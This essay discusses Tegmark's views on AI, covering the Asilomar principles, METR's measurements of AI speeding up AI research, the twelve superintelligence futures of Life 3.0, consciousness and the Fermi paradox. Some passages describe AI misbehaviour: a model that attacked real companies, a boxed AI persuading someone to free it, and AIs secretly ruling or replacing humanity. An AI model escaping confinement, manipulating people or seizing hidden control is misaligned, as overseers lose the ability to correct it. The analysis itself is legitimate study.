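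He also hoped AI would help automate such proofs, and this has partly happened. By 2026 AI systems were writing long mathematical proofs that a computer program could check line by line. The same method suits software written by AI. The AI can supply a proof that the program meets its specification, so the user has to trust only the checker. Somebody must still write the specification, and Russell and colleagues note that this can be harder than writing the code.

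Proofs about AI systems are much less advanced. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, for instance that no slight change to a particular photograph will alter the label the network gives it. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will behave well in open-ended work. Anthropic investigated why its model had attacked real companies by replaying the episodes many times and counting what the model did.

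Machine-checked mathematics doesn't close this gap. A theorem about prime numbers depends on no facts about the world, and mathematicians can state exactly what they want proved. For a car, φ includes assumptions about the grip of the road and the behaviour of other drivers, and ψ has to capture what people mean by driving safely. A checker can confirm that ψ follows from φ, but engineers have to find out by other means whether φ is true and whether ψ is what people want.

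### Twenty-three principles

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, to see whether the field could agree on how people should develop AI. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting. The organisers collected reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and condensed them into a list. They surveyed the attendees in advance and revised the list heavily. At the meeting, small groups discussed the wording and sometimes produced rival versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed participants on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported.

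The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Four of them relate most directly to Tegmark's discussion with Fridman.

Under principle 5, teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Principle 10 is that developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour can be assured to match human values "throughout their operation". This covers Tegmark's worry that a machine might not retain its goals, but the principle doesn't specify what would count as assurance. Principle 22 allows systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could lead to rapid growth, but requires "strict safety and control measures" for them. It is unclear whether this applies to an ordinary AI model that engineers use to help build the next one. Under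 principle 23, developers should create superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

The 90% rule favoured wording that people could accept for different reasons. Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with this one as written. But he disliked what he took to be its implication that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he worried much more about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, defended the principle by comparison with cryptography, where researchers assume the worst case and lose little if they are wrong.

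### Whose values?

Tegmark tells Fridman that value alignment is a philosophical problem as well as a technical one. People disagree about values, so somebody must work out a fair compromise. He says this can't be left to "tech nerds like myself". If nobody discusses it before AGI arrives, he expects "a bunch of dudes in some tech company" to decide.

The Asilomar principles don't settle which human values AI should follow. Principle 10 refers to human values without choosing among them. Principle 11 lists dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, which can conflict with one another, and principle 2 includes the choice of values among the questions that need research funding. The institute holds these conferences by invitation and mainly for AI experts, so agreement among 90% of the participants is no evidence that other people agree.

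Companies have meanwhile had to decide how their chatbots should answer contentious requests. OpenAI publishes its choices in the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also sets the firm boundaries within which its models follow what people want. This is close to the outcome that Tegmark feared, although outsiders can at least read the document and object to it. In a February 2026 statement listed on the Future of Life Institute's website, Tegmark objected to leaving people's rights and safety "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on legislators to write limits into law.

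### From shared principles to a call for prohibition

The obvious criticism of the Asilomar principles is that they aren't binding. A company that breaks one pays no fine, and most are too vague to show that a company has broken them. California's legislature endorsed all 23 as guiding values in a resolution (reproduced in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*), but such a resolution gives AI companies no new legal duties.

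The Future of Life Institute replies that many people regard the principles as formative for later work on AI ethics and governance, and that meetings between experts improve common understanding, though it is judging its own work. Shared expectations can still matter without a penalty for breaking them, because employees and journalists can cite an agreed standard when they criticize a company. These expectations worked poorly for principle 5. Nine years after Asilomar, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" on safety.

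The institute's own demands have grown stronger. In a March 2023 open letter, it called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed, but the leading companies went on to build stronger models. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed that statement. The 2017 principles allowed developers to go ahead if they took strict precautions and served shared ideals, whereas the 2025 statement puts the burden of proof on developers and would give the public a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence.

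### What company leaders now say

Tegmark says in the recording that people from companies always insisted on discussion panels there was nothing to worry about, and only academics sometimes expressed concern. He quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man believe something when his income depends on not believing it. Tegmark adds that many company people were privately just as concerned, but that no chief executive wanted to be quoted next to a picture of the Terminator.

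This was already a little too sweeping in 2018, because many company researchers had signed the 2015 letter, and it no longer describes the heads of several leading companies. In his September essay, Amodei lists loss of control over AI systems among the serious risks and argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

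Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and is not a fixed chance like a roll of the dice. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also wants to limit how fast AI can help build its successors, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can work on the next one. This limit is far more specific than principle 22 but much weaker than the prohibition that Tegmark's institute wants. Amodei argues that not building the technology would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

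Sinclair's point about income also applies to people who admit the risks. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, welcomes Amodei's warning but thinks his moral concerns and financial interests can't be reconciled. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He also criticises the September essay for comparing METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf argues that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on banks that ignore them. The laws Amodei proposed in November would give the government some of that power over AI companies, including the power to block dangerous training.

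## Long-term futures with superintelligence

Tegmark expects the step that matters most to come when machines become better than people at AI research, and Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would slow that step. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, Tegmark calls it a "really whopping" change, bigger than the one he expects when machines do most jobs better than people.

### When machines do the research

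The idea that machines could speed up their own development predates Tegmark's work. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. He called the result an intelligence explosion. It would lead to a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human at every mental task.

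In the prelude to *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) tells this as a story. A secret team inside a company, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus and launches it at nine on a Friday morning. Prometheus is slightly worse than the team at programming AI systems, but its speed makes up for this. By ten it has redesigned itself once. By two in the afternoon version 5.0 far exceeds the team's benchmarks, and by nightfall the Omegas put version 10.0 to work earning money.

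Whether real progress would speed up like this depends on how much each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months. If each later one takes half as long as the last, the total time never exceeds 24 months, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … approaches 24. If each takes 90% as long, the total approaches ten years. But if AI halves the wait once and then has no further effect, a new generation arrives every six months indefinitely, so progress is faster but doesn't explode.

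The evaluator METR found roughly one such halving at Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

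Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

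These reports conflict less than they seem. Faster coding does little to speed up the whole process if researchers then have to wait for experiments to finish, and AI can contribute a great deal to progress without raising its rate if the remaining problems are getting harder. The two companies may also differ. METR's estimate is more credible than a company's own because METR is independent, but the 1.4 is probably a better guide to the industry than the 1.9.

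METR also tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed, though the lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

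Models are also weaker at judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what is worth studying is a large part of research, so a machine could be an excellent programmer and still need people to choose what to study.

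In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. The doubled pace counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel out any gain from extra AI labour, though the shortage could still slow progress later.

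### Famous proofs and freelance work

Tegmark had said that AI producing proofs like Andrew Wiles's would be a sign that AGI was close, and AI has since proved several famous conjectures. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers.

Yet AI still fails at much ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic (November 2026) reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. A machine that could do everything people can would score far higher.

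AI became good at mathematics early partly because a computer can check a proof, so developers can let a model make huge numbers of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. Newsroom America notes that this training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Great proofs therefore turned out to be a poor sign that a machine could do everything else, though they may still be a fair sign that AGI is only a few years away. When Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, and the top score rose about sixteenfold in roughly a year.

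### The book's twelve futures

Chapter 5 of *Life 3.0* describes twelve futures, which Tegmark does not list in the recording. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute. Some of the futures include uploads, people whose minds run on computers.

| Scenario | Superintelligence? | Who is in control | What becomes of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Nobody; property rights keep the peace | They live alongside cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
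| Benevolent dictator | Yes | The AI, openly | They live under strict rules that most of them welcome |
| Protector god | Yes | The AI, in secret | They feel in charge of their own lives |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | The AI, but only to prevent a rival superintelligence | They carry on, but technology stops advancing |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Whoever confines the AI | They gain enormous wealth and power, for good or ill |
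| Zookeeper | Yes | The AI | A few survive, unhappily |
| Conquerors | Yes | The AI | The AI gets rid of them |
| Descendants | Yes | The AI | They die out, proud of their successors |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | People, cyborgs and uploads | They share everything and have a guaranteed income |
| 1984 | No | A human surveillance state | They live under permanent research bans |
| Reversion | No | People | They return to a life like that of the Amish |
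| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | They kill themselves off by other means |

People control a superintelligence in only one of these futures, the enslaved god. In each of the four futures without superintelligence, something has to prevent it from being built. In the egalitarian utopia, nobody has an incentive to build it, as Innovation Vista explains. Since 2025, Tegmark's institute has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but this doesn't exactly match any of the four futures because it would end once scientists and the public agreed to go ahead.

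The Omegas show how people might keep an enslaved god. Prometheus has no internet connection and can only send messages and documents to a computer that the team controls. The programs it writes for customers run inside a virtual machine. One of them transcribes an audio file, and then the team's system erases the program's memory. These restrictions limit what the Omegas can sell. They avoid computer games because a game needs full access to the player's hardware, and they sell films instead, which they think can't help Prometheus escape. But a machine that understands its audience well might use films to persuade somebody to let it out.

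If the enslaved god stays confined, the outcome depends on the people who control it. In the story, they are a few employees acting in secret, which falls far short of Asilomar principle 23's ideal of serving all humanity. The machine's welfare may matter too. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, Tegmark writes that boxing a conscious AI could also be called "imprisonment in solitary confinement".

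The protector god is an AI that has all the power but hides. It wants people to be happy, and they are happier if they feel that they run their own lives, so it helps only in ways that preserve this feeling. To stay hidden, it must let some people die whom it could save. If a country had about 100 fatal accidents at sea each year, and chance moved the number up or down by about 10, a year with none would reveal the AI. Preventing 10 a year would look like luck at first, but chance moves a 25-year average by only about 2, so statisticians would eventually notice the drop. The AI could save more people by secretly giving an engineer the idea for a safer hull, but it still couldn't save everyone it was able to without being noticed. Whoever builds a protector god also decides for every later generation, because people who don't know it exists can't argue about its rules, as they could under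 a benevolent dictator.

In the descendants scenario, AIs replace humanity but give it a graceful exit. People come to see them as worthy successors, much as parents are proud of a child who achieves what they could only dream of. The main difference from the conquerors scenario is how people feel about dying out, since those who wanted human grandchildren would not have them in either case. People's approval is weak evidence that the outcome is good, because a superintelligence capable of replacing humanity could probably also persuade people to be pleased about it.

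### Asking what people want first

The study guide SuperSummary points out that Tegmark presents none of these futures as the expected one. He tells Fridman that people spend too much time asking what will happen, as if they were "passive bystanders", when they are creating the future themselves. He compares this to giving career advice. A student who can talk only about getting cancer or being run over will end up a paranoid hypochondriac, he says, but one who knows where she wants to be can work out how to get past the obstacles. He also expects shared goals to motivate people, and thinks everyone can already agree to aim for AGI "that doesn't overpower us, but that empowers us".

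An unsigned review on PrometheusRoot calls the scenarios thought-provoking but complains that they encourage readers to browse the options rather than commit to one. Tegmark's slogan about empowerment has the same problem, because supporters of the libertarian and egalitarian utopias could both accept it, even though the first depends on property rights and the second abolishes property.

The career comparison is also limited because a student has a lot of say over her own career, while no single company or country decides what happens with AI, and competition can lead to a future that none of them wanted. People therefore need forecasts as well as goals. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five plausible futures to help governments make decisions under uncertainty. This approach is better suited to preparing for bad outcomes, while Tegmark's is better for discovering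 that people disagree about their goals.

### A play for empty benches

Tegmark's "absolutely worst nightmare" is a version of the descendants scenario. The last humans die out proud of the machines that will succeed them, but nobody has realised that the machines are zombies, which act as if they were conscious but experience nothing. In this future, which Tegmark calls "a play for empty benches", the machines spread through the cosmos and do impressive things with no more awareness than a tape recorder.

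A future without consciousness is a nightmare only if experience is what gives everything else its value. Tegmark believes this, and SuperSummary describes him as holding that a universe without consciousness has no meaning. Philosophers disagree. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either.

Tegmark describes three positions on whether machines could be conscious. He says the philosopher Daniel Dennett equates consciousness with intelligence, so that anything that acts conscious is conscious. This simplifies Dennett, who cared about how a mind works inside as well as how it behaves. Tegmark says many leading AI researchers hold that machines can never be conscious. He sides with the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who think that some information processing is conscious and some is not, and that scientists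 should look for the equation that distinguishes the two.

Tegmark attributes to Dennett the view that machines are conscious if they act conscious, so a future with such machines would include conscious beings. If machines can never be conscious, no future without living things would include any. Only Tegmark's own view makes the outcome depend on how engineers build the machines, which is why he wants to know whether they would be conscious before anything replaces people.

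When Fridman doubts that being conscious differs from seeming conscious, Tegmark asks him to imagine having surgery with a muscle relaxant instead of an anaesthetic. He would feel excruciating pain but be unable to move, and a drug would afterwards erase the memory. Asked whether he would mind, Fridman concedes that experience seems to matter even when it doesn't change a person's behaviour.

The example supports that conclusion but doesn't show that zombies are possible. The patient would scream if the muscle relaxant wore off, and his brain is in a very different state from that of somebody under anaesthetic. A zombie would have to behave like a conscious being in every situation, and Dennett would deny that such a thing could exist.

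Tononi's integrated information theory is the best-known candidate for Tegmark's equation. It gives every physical system a score, Φ, for how far the causes and effects within the whole go beyond those within its separate parts. A network in which signals only travel forwards scores zero, however intelligent its output. Because the score depends on physical wiring and not on software, supporters of the theory say that an ordinary digital computer would experience almost nothing even while simulating a human brain. If they are right, AGI on today's kind of chip would lead to the future Tegmark warns about, with almost no one there to experience it. But the theory's emphasis on wiring fits poorly with his claim that consciousness depends on the pattern of information processing.

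The theory did not do well in its biggest test. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the Cogitate Consortium had supporters of two rival theories commit to predictions, then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images such as faces and letters. Supporters of Tononi's theory expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible. Some activity there lasted that long, but the researchers did not find the synchrony. Supporters of the rival theory, which holds that the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it widely, predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared, but this was largely absent.

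Critics doubt that any such experiment could confirm Tononi's theory. Doerig and colleagues argued in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019) that engineers could in principle replace any network with feedback loops with a forward-only one that gives the same answers, including the same reports of experience. Under the theory, only the first would be conscious, but no behavioural test could tell them apart. In 2025 about 100 researchers argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that the theory was unscientific because nobody could test its central claims. Tononi and other supporters rejected this.

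Tegmark also wants a scanner that could tell doctors whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. Researchers inspired by Tononi's theory have built a device close to this, which sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures the complexity of the response. They calibrated it partly on people who could say afterwards whether they had experienced anything. Relying on such reports is much less reliable for a language model, because it has learned from human writing how to talk about experience whether or not it has any.

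### Alone in the observable universe

An empty future would matter even more if there are no other civilisations. Tegmark starts by assuming we don't know how likely a planet is to produce a civilisation with telescopes and computers. The chance might be one in a hundred or one in 10²⁰, and he treats every power of ten as equally likely. If civilisations are a thousand times rarer, the nearest one is typically ten times farther away, because volume grows with the cube of distance. So every power of ten is also equally likely for the distance to the nearest civilisation.

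He starts at 10¹⁶ metres, about one light-year, because people would already have noticed anybody much closer. The observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach Earth, ends at roughly 10²⁶ metres. He doesn't say where the range of possible distances stops, and the answer depends on it. If the upper limit is 10 to the power U metres, then:

chance of being alone = (U − 26) / (U − 16)

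Tegmark also mentions that the Milky Way has over a billion Earth-like planets, many billions of years older than Earth, and that there is little evidence of visitors from any of them. If this rules out other civilisations in the galaxy, the range starts at about 10²¹ metres instead, and 21 replaces 16 in the formula.

| Upper limit in metres | Chance of being alone, starting at 10¹⁶ | Chance of being alone, starting at 10²¹ |
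|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0% | 0% |
| 10³⁰ | 29% | 44% |
| 10³⁶ | 50% | 67% |
| 10⁴⁶ | 67% | 80% |
| 10¹¹⁶ | 90% | 95% |

With Tegmark's starting point, his guess that humans are alone has a better than even chance of being right only if the upper limit is above 10³⁶ metres. At that distance, civilisations would be 10³⁰ times rarer than one per observable universe. Nobody knows how improbable the first living cell was, so such rarity is not absurd, but it is an assumption about biology that doesn't follow from equal odds.

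*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) includes that uncertainty in the calculation. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when there are so many old planets. The usual estimates multiply best guesses for each step, such as how often life begins and how often it becomes intelligent. In a toy example, nine such factors each lie between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, so an empty galaxy looks practically impossible. But when a computer repeatedly draws all nine factors at random, about 21% of the galaxies turn out empty, because a few very small factors are enough to make civilisations very unlikely.

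Using ranges based on the scientific literature, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that humans are alone in the observable universe at 39% to 85%. Tegmark's formula gives the same range when its upper distance limit is between about 10³² and 10⁸³ metres. His guess that humans are alone is therefore reasonable, but he has no grounds for much confidence in it.

The silence might also be a warning. Tegmark says some major roadblock must stand between lifeless matter and a civilisation that settles the cosmos. He is delighted whenever NASA fails to find life on Mars, because this suggests the roadblock was the origin of life, which humanity's ancestors have already passed. Finding that simple life is common would make it more likely that civilisations usually destroy themselves soon after developing advanced technology.

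Tegmark thinks it is safest to assume that nobody will rescue humanity if it fails. This holds even if he is wrong that humanity is alone. If the nearest civilisation is 10²⁵ metres away, well inside the observable universe, its help would take at least a billion years to arrive.
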